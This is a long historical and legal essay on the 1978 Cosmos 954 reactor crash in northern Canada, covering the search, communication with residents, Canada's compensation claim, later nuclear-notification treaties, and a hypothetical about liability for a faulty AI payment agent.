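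The second fault appeared when the American NEST teams went home. The first left on 8 March and the last about two weeks later. Canada had scientists to replace them, but many had never done this kind of work, and the AECB rotated its people so quickly that "rarely did a familiar face return". NAST filled the gaps with its own members, and the search continued less efficiently than before.

The cold made the shortage worse. The US Department of Energy concluded in its report that such work in severe conditions needs two to three times as many people as planners would expect in fair weather. Batteries ran down so fast that searchers kept their instruments inside their parkas. About ten days into the operation, a helicopter failed to restart, stranding seventeen people overnight in a blizzard, including Americans from Las Vegas who had never experienced a northern winter.

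### What officials told northern residents

About 10,000 people lived in the debris field, many of them Dene, Métis or Inuit who hunted and fished there. Official statements and news reports often described the area as empty land. Officials did not tell residents that a search was coming.

Snowdrift suffered the worst of this. Its residents had received no explanation when a team in protective clothing arrived to look for radioactivity, and many residents ran. On 30 January the team declared the community clear. A general flew in the next day to reassure people that nobody had detected radiation near their homes, although the survey's spectrometer had found reactor debris somewhere near Snowdrift days before. The team had used old, insensitive Canadian hand-held instruments. Later crews with better instruments removed about 100 radioactive particles, and Snowdrift proved to be among the most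 heavily contaminated settlements in the area.

Language was a further obstacle. Chipewyan, the Dene language spoken in Snowdrift, had no word for radioactivity, so interpreters used one that means "poisonous". At Baker Lake, an Inuit community, officials first explained the search to English-speaking children and expected them to tell their parents.

The health advice was also inconsistent. On 1 March, a senior official at Atomic Energy of Canada, the state nuclear company, said the radiation was below accepted limits. Two days later, the government issued a statement calling the particles "undesirable nuisances" that did not justify any change in how people lived. Around the same time, an AECB scientist was warning people in Fort Resolution not to make tea from the top layer of snow or eat the bones of game animals.

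These statements can be reconciled. Swallowing an average particle might have given someone no more radiation than a bowel X-ray, but a few particles were much stronger, and the AECB acknowledged in 1979 that some could be dangerous to swallow or inhale. Nobody seems to have explained this to the people concerned. Power and Keeling also point out that the official estimate assumed a single particle, whereas families who lived on caribou and fish from the area might have swallowed several.

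The AECB held its first public meetings in Snowdrift and Hay River in May, four months after the crash. According to the minutes, residents asked why nobody had come to talk to them sooner, and whether the government would have done more if the satellite had hit Toronto. One asked, "If the risks are so small, why are you continuing the search?" The officials repeated their assessment of the risk. In March, the band council of Fond du Lac, in northern Saskatchewan, had asked for more than a hundred Geiger counters so that residents could measure radiation themselves. Officials eventually lent out dosimeters, which record the dose a person receives, through police posts in six communities.

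Scholars disagree about how badly all this went. Dean and Lackenbauer think the operation gave northerners credible reassurance, and they quote local newspapers that made fun of southern panic. Most of those jokes come from Yellowknife, which escaped contamination, so they are weak evidence of opinion in Fort Resolution, where people worried about the debris for decades. In 2012 an investigation of cancer there could not establish a link to radiation, and the local chief said it had given too little weight to the satellite. Power and Keeling acknowledge that their own account is limited because officials wrote most of the surviving records, including the minutes. In a later thesis on the same events, *Memories of Mistrust and Contamination* (2019), Power again contrasts the government's emphasis on success and negligible risk with its effect on Dene and Métis communities.

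### Deciding when to stop

The cabinet had ordered the searchers to continue "until there is no further risk to public health and safety", but nobody had defined what counted as a risk. By early April few searchers were left, the ice was weakening, and Garland and Bristow believed they had done all they reasonably could. More pieces probably remained, but a team could have searched for a lifetime without being sure of finding them all.

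They wrote a memorandum with an AECB representative and one of the last Americans, advising Ottawa to stop and arrange a closer search in summer, and were surprised when Ottawa agreed.

The AECB took over the second phase, from July to October, and hired a private company to carry it out. Crews now concentrated on settlements and searched them on foot with hand-held detectors. They picked up thousands of particles, including more than sixty in one back garden in Fort Smith.

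### How much of the reactor they recovered

Published figures for the area of the search range from 9,100 to 124,000 square km, mainly because they measure different things.

| Square km | What the figure describes | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| 9,100 | Ground that the Hercules aircraft surveyed with spectrometers | Dean and Lackenbauer |
| 24,000 | Extent of the recovery effort in the first phase | Dean and Lackenbauer |
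| 30,000 | The predicted strip, 600 by 50 km | calculated |
| 75,640 | Total search area, after extensions to the south | Power and Keeling |
| 124,000 | Land over which debris scattered | Power and Keeling |

The smallest figure, 9,100 square km, is doubtful. Dean and Lackenbauer say it was nearly all the territory marked out for aerial survey, yet the aircraft had flown over the entire strip by 28 January. Somebody may have copied the number with the wrong unit, since 9,100 square miles is about 23,600 square km, which is very close to their other figure.

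The figures for the amount recovered conflict far more seriously. The 2013 NNSS fact sheet gives more than 90 percent of the reactor's radioactive material. Health Canada, in *The COSMOS 954 Accident*, gives about 0.1 percent of the satellite's power source and attributes the estimate to the AECB. Power and Keeling also give 0.1 percent, but they cite Health Canada and a 1982 article, so their figure may well be the same estimate.

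The teams recovered about 65 kg of debris. This is more than the 45 kg or so of uranium that the reactor had contained, but it includes the stovepipe, steel plates and beryllium rods, so the total doesn't show how much of the fuel they found. Dean and Lackenbauer base their account of the fuel, including the count of about 3,500 particles, largely on the AECB's final report, which W.K. Gummer and three colleagues published in 1980.

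American and Canadian scientists identified the fuel as a very dense alloy of uranium with about 10 percent molybdenum (Landingham and Casey, 2012). If 3,500 particles made up 90 percent of the 45 kg of fuel, each would have weighed nearly 12 grams and measured about a centimetre across. But Power and Keeling compare most of the debris to grains of pepper. A grain of this alloy one millimetre across weighs about 9 milligrams, so 3,500 of them would weigh roughly 30 grams, or 0.07 percent of the fuel. Because the particles varied in size, this rough estimate could be several times too high or too low, but it is still close to the AECB's figure and far from the American one.

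Samples from the upper atmosphere support the same conclusion. In 1978 the US Department of Energy sent up balloons to look for the missing fuel, and described the method in *COSMOS 954 - Detection of Burnup in the Stratosphere*. Filters exposed 39 km above Alaska in June contained uranium with the unusually high share of uranium-235 characteristic of the satellite's fuel. To estimate the particles' size, the scientists pressed part of a filter against a sheet of plastic and bombarded it with neutrons. Each uranium atom that split left a track in the plastic. A large particle would have left a cluster of tracks, but only six of the 345 marks had two tracks and none had more. The average particle therefore held about 78,000 uranium atoms and had a radius of about nine millionths of a millimetre, too small for any ground team to collect.

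The balloons could not show how much of the core had become dust, because the filters caught less than a billionth of a gram. Krey, Leifer and colleagues (1979), in *Atmospheric burnup of the cosmos-954 reactor*, therefore concluded only that the samples were compatible with a partial burn-up. Near the crash area, Taylor, Hutchison and colleagues (1979), in *Cosmos 954*, measured lichens, which absorb fallout from the air, and found no more radioactivity from uranium fission than old nuclear tests had left there. Much of the missing fuel evidently did not settle on that ground as fine dust.

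The evidence supports a recovery on the order of 0.1 percent of the reactor. The claim of 90 percent cannot be right for the whole reactor, and the fact sheet that makes it also says that scientists could not collect the microscopic debris. Perhaps the number originally referred only to the larger radioactive pieces on the ground. The operation cleared dangerous objects from places where people lived and travelled, but left nearly all of the reactor where it was.

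### What the participants wanted changed

The Edmonton report concluded that NAST had been vindicated and did not recommend enlarging it. It recommended planning in advance for the whole task force and creating a way to call up experts from universities and industry at short notice.

Bristow had suggested something similar in the brief that Garland sent to Ottawa. He wanted the federal government to name a "paper team", a list of experts from several fields who would keep their ordinary jobs but have resources assigned to them and could assemble quickly after any accidental release of radioactive material. This would have cost little, and it addressed a near failure in January, when the people running the search did not know that the Geological Survey's spectrometer existed.

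The American participants took a more positive view in their report, treating part of the expense as an investment because a real emergency had tested their teams on a scale that no government would have paid for as an exercise.

Ottawa did not act on the paper team at the time. Morrison, the official historian, suspected this was because the team would have cut across federal and provincial responsibilities. Bristow thought the more likely reason was that a second such accident seemed too unlikely to worry about. Health Canada credits Cosmos 954 with making officials aware that the country needed a federal plan for nuclear emergencies, but the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979 convinced them to set one up.

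## Canada's claim for the cost of the clean-up

Canada spent almost C$14 million on Operation Morning Light and recovered C$3 million of it from the Soviet Union. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982), a legal analysis of the case, describes the claim as the first by one state against another for damage from a falling space object. By 1979, pieces of missiles, rockets and satellites had landed on foreign soil at least 45 times, with one known casualty, a cow in Cuba.

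### Liability without fault

Canada relied chiefly on the 1972 *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (the Liability Convention), which both it and the Soviet Union had joined. The treaty makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground, so the claimant has to show that the object did the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The launching state can reduce what it owes only by proving that the claimant's side caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence. When one satellite damages another in orbit, the claimant must also prove fault.

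A government can owe compensation for damage caused by a private company's rocket, because any state whose territory is used for a launch counts as a launching state. If a company launched a satellite from Florida and it crashed in Canada, the United States would be liable.

The treaty defines damage as death, injury or other harm to health, or loss of or damage to property. Compensation must restore the victim to the condition it would have been in if the damage had not occurred. The injured state presents its claim through diplomats within a year, and its citizens do not have to sue in the launching state's courts first. If a year of talks fails, either government can demand a three-member commission, whose award is binding only if both have agreed to that.

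Canada presented its claim on 23 January 1979, one day before the first anniversary of the crash.

### What Canada argued

Canada had no trouble proving whose satellite it was. The Soviet Union had reported the launch to the United Nations, one fragment had Cyrillic letters on it, and a Soviet scientist acknowledged the debris at a UN meeting three weeks after the crash.

Damage was harder to establish, because the satellite had killed nobody and destroyed no buildings. In the statement of claim that JAXA reproduces, Canada argued that radioactive debris over a large area had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use. On this view, the search was part of repairing that damage. Canada added that international law obliged it to limit its losses, so it had to start searching immediately.

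Canada also complained that Moscow had given no warning and had answered its questions late and incompletely, which made the consequences worse. This added little to the legal claim, because the treaty contains no duty to warn, Soviet liability was absolute anyway, and Canada sought no separate compensation for the lack of information. But the Soviet government was badly placed to call the search excessive because it had withheld the facts about its reactor.

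Finally, Canada argued that the satellite had violated its sovereignty by entering its airspace, and that the debris had interfered with its right to decide what happened on its territory. Schwartz and Berlin consider the claim for mere entry extremely weak. In the pollution cases they reviewed, tribunals and governments had stressed real harm. Canada had once won $25,000 despite losing no money, after an American revenue ship sank a Canadian-registered vessel smuggling liquor, but that sinking was deliberate. Schwartz and Berlin also argue that the Liability Convention replaced older and vaguer rules between the states that joined it, and its definition of damage does not include affronts to sovereignty. Little money depended on this argument, since Canada asked only for its costs.

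### Whether searching counts as damage

The legal scholar P.P.C. Haanappel raised a more awkward objection in 1978. He thought the debris had caused no measurable damage to the Canadian environment, and that the treaty could not cover the cost of preventing damage that never occurred.

Schwartz and Berlin answer with the example of a house fire. If the house burns down, the owner can recover the cost of rebuilding it from whoever is liable. If he puts the fire out halfway through, he can recover the cost of doing that. They think it would be perverse to refuse him the cost of digging a trench that stops the fire before it reaches his land, since the law is meant to encourage victims to keep losses small.

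That argument covers prevention, but much of Morning Light consisted of flying over ground that turned out to be clean. To address this, Schwartz and Berlin imagine an army that strays across a border while practising with landmines and can't say afterwards how many it laid or where. The neighbouring country sweeps the whole area and finds a few. If it had known where they were, it could have fenced off those spots cheaply. Because it didn't know, all of the land was less usable, and the sweep restored its value partly by showing that the rest was safe. Schwartz and Berlin would make the army's government pay for the entire sweep, even if no mines were found.

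Both men had trained at Canada's justice department, and Berlin worked for the federal government, so they were not neutral. No tribunal ever tested their reasoning. It fits the situation in January 1978 well, when lethal pieces of a reactor might have lain anywhere in a strip 600 km long, but it leaves unclear when the spending should stop. A victim who can charge for reassurance has little reason to economise, and the only limit is the rule that the measures must be reasonable. Moscow could have asked whether it was reasonable to spend C$14 million on recovering perhaps a thousandth of a reactor. Canada could have replied that it had not known how little it would find.

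### Who paid

Canada claimed well under half of what it had spent.

| | Spent (C$) | Claimed (C$) | Share claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one, 24 January to 20 April 1978 | 12,048,239.11 | 4,414,348.86 | 37% |
| Phase two, 21 April to 15 October 1978 | 1,921,904.55 | 1,626,825.84 | 85% |
| Total | 13,970,143.66 | 6,041,174.70 | 43% |

Canada left out of its claim the costs it would have paid anyway, such as government staff wages. According to *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* (1989), a note in the Canadian Yearbook of International Law, it did so because it read the treaty's rule on compensation strictly. Soldiers and military aircraft did most of the work in the first phase, while a private company carried out the second, which probably explains why Canada claimed a much larger share of the second phase's cost.

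The Soviet Union paid C$3 million, which was 49.7 percent of Canada's claim and 21.5 percent of the cost of the clean-up. Canadian taxpayers covered the remaining C$10,970,143.66.

American taxpayers covered the American share of the cost, which Schwartz and Berlin put at about three million dollars, including two million that the United States would not otherwise have spent. The United States had never made repayment a condition of its help, and Canada left the American costs out of its claim, so the Soviet Union benefited from this generosity too. If the United States had billed Canada, Canada could have tried to pass the bill on to the Soviet Union, but the United States had suffered no damage of its own to claim for. Schwartz and Berlin also doubt that a state could ever recover the annual cost of keeping a team like NEST ready. A country that prepares for such accidents, or helps a neighbour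 with one, mostly pays for it itself.

### A payment without an admission

Negotiations began more than a year after Canada filed its claim. The two sides met in February, June and November 1980 and signed a protocol in Moscow on 2 April 1981, more than three years after the crash. Canada had not asked for interest on the delay.

The protocol has three short articles. The Soviet Union agreed to pay, Canada agreed to accept the money "in full and final settlement", and the agreement took effect on signature. The text contains no admission of liability and no mention of the Liability Convention. Canada gave up the right it had reserved to claim again if more damage came to light.

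Scholars disagree about what the settlement shows about the treaty. Pietkiewicz (2023), in *The “Liability Convention” in a Clash with Practice*, concludes from it that states had never put the treaty to use, which is true in the sense that no commission ever applied it. The *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* note argues that a payment of half the claim does not prove the treaty inadequate, and points to earlier lump-sum settlements and the politics of the talks. The treaty at least gave Canada a defendant, a deadline and a standard that did not require proof of what had gone wrong aboard the satellite. It could not force the Soviet Union to pay, because a commission's award would have been only a recommendation without Soviet consent. Canada may therefore have done better by accepting half the money without an admission of liability than by seeking a favourable award that Moscow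 could ignore.

### When the operator is a company

Suppose a company in California runs an AI agent with access to the accounts of 100,000 Canadian businesses, and a fault makes it pay a C$1,000 invoice twice at 500 of them. The direct loss is C$500,000. But nobody knows at first which businesses the fault affected, so all 100,000 have to check their accounts. At C$200 a check, the search costs C$20 million, forty times the loss. This would be a worse form of Canada's minefield problem, with the difference that private firms would have to do most of the searching.

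No treaty lets Canada bill the United States for cleaning up after an American company's AI system. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires its members to provide remedies under their own laws, but it does not make a state liable to other states for what its companies' systems do. AI law has no equivalent of the space-law rule that makes the United States liable for damage caused by a private rocket launched from Florida.

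Canada would have to fall back on general international law. The nearest precedent is an arbitration over a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes had damaged farmland in Washington State. The arbitrators held Canada liable, on the principle that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another, if the injury is established by clear and convincing evidence. A lawyer could try to extend this principle to software. However, the arbitrators could rule only because both governments had agreed to arbitration, and a government that had supervised its AI companies with reasonable care could argue that it had not permitted the injury.

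### Liability law in 2026

The victims would therefore have to pursue the company, and it is unclear whether they would win under American law. The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) found few precedents that settle whether the developer or the user pays when an agent does harm. The main American law against hacking requires proof of intent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*), and it is hard to show that anyone intended what an agent did by itself. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

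Several proposals in Congress would change this, though none had become law by early December 2026. They differ mainly in how much a victim would have to prove. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. Under the text on congress.wiki, someone who blames a defective design would generally have to prove that the developer could have adopted a reasonable safer one, which is hard for an outsider who can't inspect the model. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy covers hacking by agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that it would expose both developers and operators to civil and criminal liability. This bill also depends on fault. Stanciuc describes the developer's offence as failing to put reasonable limits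 on a model's hacking skills.

Two drafts come closer to the space treaty. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act as making it easier for third parties to sue. The act would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That wording fits the double-paying agent well, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), emphasises civil penalties, which punish a company without necessarily compensating anyone.

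American courts also presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress has clearly said otherwise. A Canadian business that was harmed would therefore need either wording in the act that clearly extends it abroad or a Canadian judgment that an American court was willing to enforce.

Open-weight models make it even harder to find someone to pay. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has drafted a model bill that would hold a developer strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from its released weights, including versions modified by others. Claimants could then sue the original developer even though it could no longer switch the copies off. The bill would not help with a long series of small losses.

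The European Union has gone further than the United States in enacted law. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant has to show that a defect caused damage, but not that the maker was negligent, and a court can presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. If the maker is outside the EU, the claimant can claim against its importer or representative there. But only individuals can claim, and the directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help a business whose AI agent had paid an invoice twice. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

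In Canada, a federal bill on high-impact AI systems lapsed in January 2025, and victims rely on the ordinary law of contract, negligence and consumer protection. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal applied that law when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger could sue a company he had dealt with, in his own province, over a few hundred dollars.

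A government would have a harder time recovering its own search costs. Many American courts do not let public bodies recover the cost of an emergency response from whoever caused the emergency unless a statute allows it. Canada's entire 1979 claim was for such costs.

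## Notification agreements made after 1978

The first treaty that obliged governments to warn one another of a nuclear accident came more than eight years after Cosmos 954 crashed, and was prompted by a far worse accident. In 1978 the United States called for a ban on satellites carrying radioactive material, and Canada and several European countries followed. That November the United Nations authorised its space committee to set up a working group, according to Health Canada's page on the crash. The group issued a technical report in 1981, and the committee's lawyers then tried to draft rules on the subject. Sholtis and Rashkow, who worked for the US Energy and State departments, wrote that the lawyers could not agree on a full set of principles but had settled a few points, including notice of a re-entry.

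### Cosmos 1402 falls before any rule exists

While those talks continued, a second reactor fell, this time from Cosmos 1402, a satellite of the same type as Cosmos 954. On 28 December 1982 the system that should have lifted its reactor to a high orbit failed, and the satellite split into three parts. The antenna burned up two days later. The main body fell into the Indian Ocean on 23 January 1983, and the reactor core came down over the South Atlantic on 7 February.

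When Cosmos 1402 failed, no agreement yet required Moscow or Washington to warn anyone, but governments had largely formed a habit of doing so. The satellite's main body fell 26 days after the failure and its core 41 days after it, compared with 18 days for Cosmos 954. The United States, Canada, Australia and at least six other countries in Europe and the Gulf used the time to put emergency teams on alert. Unlike in 1978, the public also knew in advance, and an American newspaper printed the likely day of the crash two days ahead.

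Other governments still had no way to check what the Soviet Union told them about the reactor. Soviet engineers had redesigned it so that the core would burn up completely, but Soviet officials had said much the same about Cosmos 954. This time the assurance seems to have been right, because scientists later estimated that about 44 kg of the satellite's uranium had dispersed in the stratosphere, which would be most of its fuel. Since everything fell over the oceans, no country had to ask for help or search for debris.

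### Chernobyl and the three agreements

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government made no public announcement for two days, and by then workers at a Swedish nuclear power station had detected the fallout. On 26 September, IAEA member states adopted two treaties, the Notification Convention (Centre for International Law, *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986) and the Assistance Convention (IAEA, *Convention on assistance in the case of a nuclear accident*, 1986). The Assistance Convention took effect in February 1987, and the Soviet Union and its republics of Ukraine and Byelorussia were three of the first four states to join it.

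The last of these agreements was the UN General Assembly's *Principles Relevant to the Use of Nuclear Power Sources in Outer Space* (1992). It ended a chain of events that began with Cosmos 954 almost fifteen years earlier, as Terekhov (1993) notes in *Review and Revision of the Principles*. The principles are a General Assembly resolution, so they recommend conduct to states but do not bind them as a treaty would.

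| | Notification Convention, 1986 | Assistance Convention, 1986 | Space principles, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An accident whose radioactive release may cross a border and matter for safety there | A request from a state that needs help | A malfunction that may bring radioactive material back to Earth |
| Who tells whom | The state responsible for the facility tells states that may be affected, and the IAEA | The state in need tells other members or the IAEA what it requires | The launching state tells "States concerned" and the UN Secretary-General |
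| Who directs help | No rule | The requesting state, on its own territory | No rule |
| Who pays | No rule | The requesting state, unless the helper works for free | The launching state |
| Legal force | Binding, but states can opt out of arbitration | Binding, with further opt-outs | Recommendation |

### Who has to speak, and what they have to say

The Notification Convention covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which would include one in orbit, and lists the isotope generators that power some spacecraft. A government must report an accident at a private company's plant as well as one at its own. It must notify other states "forthwith", though the treaty sets no limit in hours.

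The first message gives the nature, time and place of the accident. The government must then send what it knows about the cause, the amount and form of the material released, the weather that will carry it, any radiation measurements, and protective steps taken or planned. It must also send updates and, where reasonably practicable, answer questions promptly. Each member names a contact point available at all hours, and the IAEA keeps the list. In 1978, Canada put its questions to the Soviet ambassador and waited 56 days for the first written information.

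The 1992 principles seem to address Canada's questions about Cosmos 954. As soon as a launching state knows of a malfunction, it should provide the data needed to predict where the spacecraft will fall, the type of power source, and the probable form and amount of the fuel likely to reach the ground. It should send updates more often as re-entry approaches. By this standard, Moscow would have had to start reporting in early January 1978, when it lost control of the satellite, and to give at least an estimate of how much uranium might land.

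In 1978, however, the useful warning came from the United States, which had not launched the satellite. The Notification Convention would not have required that warning, because it places the duty to notify on the state responsible for the accident and none on a state that sees it coming. Under the principles, every state with tracking facilities should tell the Secretary-General and the state concerned what it knows as promptly as possible. This provision comes closer than anything else in the three texts to answering Weiss's question about whom to warn.

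The principles have two weaknesses. An observing state's duty begins "upon the notification of an expected re-entry", so a launching state that stays silent arguably postpones every other state's duty as well. The principles also do not define which states are "concerned", and until the last hours nearly every country under a satellite's path could claim to be.

### Help on the ground and its price

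The Assistance Convention turned much of what Canada and the United States had worked out in Edmonton into general rules. The state that asks for help directs the operation on its territory. The assisting state names someone to supervise its people and equipment in cooperation with the local authorities. A state that receives a request must decide promptly whether it can help, but it may refuse.

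Members also have to tell the IAEA in advance, within the limits of their capabilities, which experts and equipment they could lend. If the Geological Survey had been on such a list, staff at the Edmonton base might have found its spectrometer sooner.

The cost rules are less generous than American practice was in 1978. A helper may work without charge, and it should consider where the accident began and the needs of developing countries when deciding whether to do so. If it does charge, the country that asked for help pays, even if the accident began somewhere else. That country must also protect the helpers from lawsuits and compensate them for deaths, injuries and lost equipment, so a poor country could receive a large bill for a disaster it had no part in causing.

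Under the 1992 principles, compensation for damage caused by a nuclear-powered spacecraft should include the cost of search, recovery and clean-up, including help from third parties. If this had been settled law in 1979, it would have removed the objection that Canada's search costs were not "damage" under the 1972 Liability Convention. It would also have given Canada grounds to claim for American help if Washington had charged for it.

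Under the convention, either side can end the assistance by written notice after consulting the other. The helper does not have to stay until someone can take over, so the convention would not have prevented the shortage of skilled searchers that followed NEST's departure in March 1978.

### What a government can still avoid

The Notification Convention still allows some military secrecy, though less than one might expect. It covers reactors "wherever located", including naval reactors. Its list of covered facilities and activities omits nuclear weapons, and states only "may notify" others of accidents outside that list. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have said they would report weapons accidents voluntarily.

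A larger gap is that the state with the accident decides whether its effects could matter abroad. The convention provides no penalty if that state decides wrongly or dishonestly. A neighbour can demand arbitration or go to the International Court of Justice after a year of failed talks, but a state can exempt itself from both when it joins. The Assistance Convention also lets members opt out of its rules on immunity and on claims against helpers. The space principles are not binding, and many of their requirements are qualified by phrases such as "to the extent possible". They apply only to reactors and generators that make electricity on board, which excludes nuclear propulsion.

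These weaknesses are serious if the aim is to force a secretive government to talk. They matter less for a government that is willing to talk but has never had to. Such a government now has a list of contacts, a list of what to say and an agency that will pass the message on, which even friendly governments lacked in 1978.

### Canada's plan and the joint plan with the United States

In 1984 Trudeau gave the health department the lead in developing Canada's national nuclear emergency plan, according to Health Canada's *Development of the Federal Nuclear Emergency Plan*, and the first edition appeared that September. The fifth edition, Health Canada's *Federal Nuclear Emergency Plan Part 1* (2014), includes the re-entry of a nuclear-powered satellite among the emergencies it covers. The Government of Canada's *How Canada prepares for radiological and nuclear emergencies* still lists falling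 space debris as a possible cause of such emergencies and counts more than 18 federal organisations in the plan.

The plan addresses several of the faults that the Edmonton base reported in 1978. Experts from different departments now belong to one technical assessment group, chaired by Health Canada, and send their findings through a common structure under the Government Operations Centre, the federal emergency hub. This resembles the "paper team" that Bristow proposed. The minister of public safety normally coordinates the federal response, while provinces and territories decide on measures such as evacuation. But the prime minister's office or the Privy Council Office, which supports the cabinet, still has to confirm the lead minister in each emergency. The plan also does not cover long-term recovery, and the government may appoint a different minister to lead it.

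In June 2019 an IAEA team reviewed Canada's emergency arrangements, mainly those for nuclear power stations. *Peer Appraisal of the Arrangements in Canada Regarding Preparedness and Response* (2019) called the system mature, but recommended a detailed strategy for monitoring radiation and detailed arrangements for ending an emergency. The searchers in 1978 had also struggled to decide when to stop. The agency returned in June 2023 to check on progress, according to the Government of Canada's *International Atomic Energy Agency Emergency Preparedness Review Mission to Canada*. Since 2018 Canada has also had written criteria for the radiation readings at which officials should consider protecting people. Health Canada sought comments on an update in July and August 2026, according to its *Recommendations for nuclear emergency protection strategies in Canada* (2026).

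Canada and the United States had a general agreement on civil emergency planning from 1967, according to Public Safety Canada's *Compendium of U.S. - Canada Emergency Management Assistance Mechanisms* (2022), but the participants' accounts of Morning Light do not mention it. In April 1996, the two governments signed the Joint Radiological Emergency Response Plan, which covers events that affect both countries and events in one country that require the other's help. Health Canada's *International Coordination of Nuclear Emergency Preparedness and Response* traces the plan to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and does not mention Cosmos 954.

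The plan sets out how the two governments alert each other and support affected provinces and states. They must hold a notification drill every year and an exercise every three years, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *International Plans and Conventions*. In 2022, Public Safety Canada still listed the plan, which by then it administered with FEMA, the US disaster agency. A separate 2017 document covers chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive incidents. Under it, the country receiving equipment or specialists sets their priorities, but the lending country can refuse if it may need them at home.

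The largest recent rehearsal was Cobalt Magnet 25, which ran from 14 to 21 March 2025. NNSA (2025), the US agency for nuclear security, announced it as an exercise for more than 70 American and Canadian agencies. According to Canadian Nuclear Laboratories' *CNL spotlights emergency response capabilities in major nuclear emergency exercise*, more than 3,000 people took part, and it was one of Canada's biggest such exercises in decades. They responded to a simulated accident in the used-fuel pool of a power station in Michigan, close to Ontario. NNSA reports that the participants included NEST, which had searched for Cosmos 954.

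Ontario wanted to find out how well federal, provincial and international agreements worked together, according to the NRC presentation *Exploring the Advantages of a Collaborative Full-Scale Exercise Engagement*. The early findings in the NNSS's *FRMAC Exercise Updates* (2025) include a need for clearer procedures when a release crosses a state or international boundary, even though Canada and the United States had by then had a joint plan for almost 29 years. A falling satellite would be harder to handle than the exercise, which involved a power station whose location and operator everyone knew.

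### A farmer finds a piece of a spacecraft

In February 2024 a piece of an American spacecraft fell on Saskatchewan, and the Canadian authorities didn't learn where it had landed until the spring. The piece carried no nuclear material, so none of the three agreements required anyone to report it. But Canada and the United States already had a routine channel for warnings about falling objects, which worked as designed.

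The object was the "trunk" of a SpaceX Crew Dragon, a hollow cylinder that carries cargo and supplies the capsule with solar power. It was about 3.7 metres across and weighed about 2.9 tonnes. The capsule released the trunk before bringing four private astronauts home on 9 February, and the trunk stayed in orbit until atmospheric drag brought it down. The fullest account is *The Axiom Mission 3 debris find in Ituna, Saskatchewan* (2025), by Scott, Fuller and Young of Canada's defence research agency and armed forces.

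The channel has three stages:

1. The US Space Force's 18th Space Defense Squadron tracks objects in orbit. It generally issues a message within four days of a predicted re-entry if the object's radar cross-section is larger than one square metre. The message gives the expected time and place.
2. The Canadian Space Operations Centre, a military unit, receives these messages and judges how much each object should concern Canada.
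3. If the concern is high, the unit informs the Government Operations Centre, which can alert federal departments, the provinces and the company that runs Canadian air traffic control.

The first message about the trunk arrived on 25 February, the day before it fell. The squadron had published no orbital data on the trunk for the previous ten days, and Scott and colleagues could not determine whether it had tracked the trunk by other means. The Canadian centre mentioned the coming re-entry in its daily email to government users but rated the concern "low", so under its rules it did not pass the warning on to anyone else.

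At about 4 a.m. on 26 February, the trunk crossed southern Alberta, where a private meteor camera filmed it through heavy cloud. Some weeks later Barry Sawchuk, a grain farmer south of Ituna, found wreckage in a field while preparing his land for the growing season. People in the area found five pieces in all, the longest about 2.5 metres. Canada reported the debris to the United Nations on 30 May (United Nations, *Information furnished in conformity with the Agreement on the Rescue of Astronauts*, 2024) and formally notified the United States as the launching state. SpaceX got the fragments back, and the two governments arranged for it to compensate the landowners.

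Nobody was hurt, partly because few people live there and most were indoors. Scott and colleagues estimated that the falling pieces could together have struck anyone within an area of about 290 square metres. In a district with 0.4 to 1 person per square kilometre, the odds of a casualty would be between about 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 3,400, which exceeds NASA's limit. In a city with 1,000 people per square kilometre, all of them outdoors, the same calculation gives 0.29 expected casualties. The average piece weighed around 60 kg in their model, and pieces could have fallen to the altitudes where airliners fly within minutes of the break-up.

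### Why ten square metres was the wrong test

The Canadian centre rated the trunk "low" because its radar cross-section did not exceed ten square metres, the centre's threshold for considering an object likely to survive re-entry. Radar cross-section measures how strongly an object reflects radar. It is expressed in square metres, but it depends on shape, material and angle as well as size. Seen from the side, the trunk measured 3.7 by 3.6 metres, or roughly 13 square metres, so a test of its physical size could have given a different answer.

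The more important mistake was to treat a strong echo as a sign that an object would survive. Survival depends largely on an object's material. The trunk was partly carbon fibre, and Scott and colleagues cite tests from 2019 in which such materials withstood the heat of re-entry better than models predicted. They think the trunk held together until about 40 km above the ground, whereas engineers expect most objects to break up at about 80 km.

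Evidence against the assumption was already public. The register of recovered space objects kept by UNOOSA, the UN's space office, lists three pieces of an earlier Dragon trunk found in New South Wales, Australia, in July 2022, nineteen months before the trunk fell on Saskatchewan. One piece was 3.2 metres long and weighed 100 kg. However, the Canadian test was based on the strength of the radar echo and did not include whether the same kind of object had survived re-entry before.

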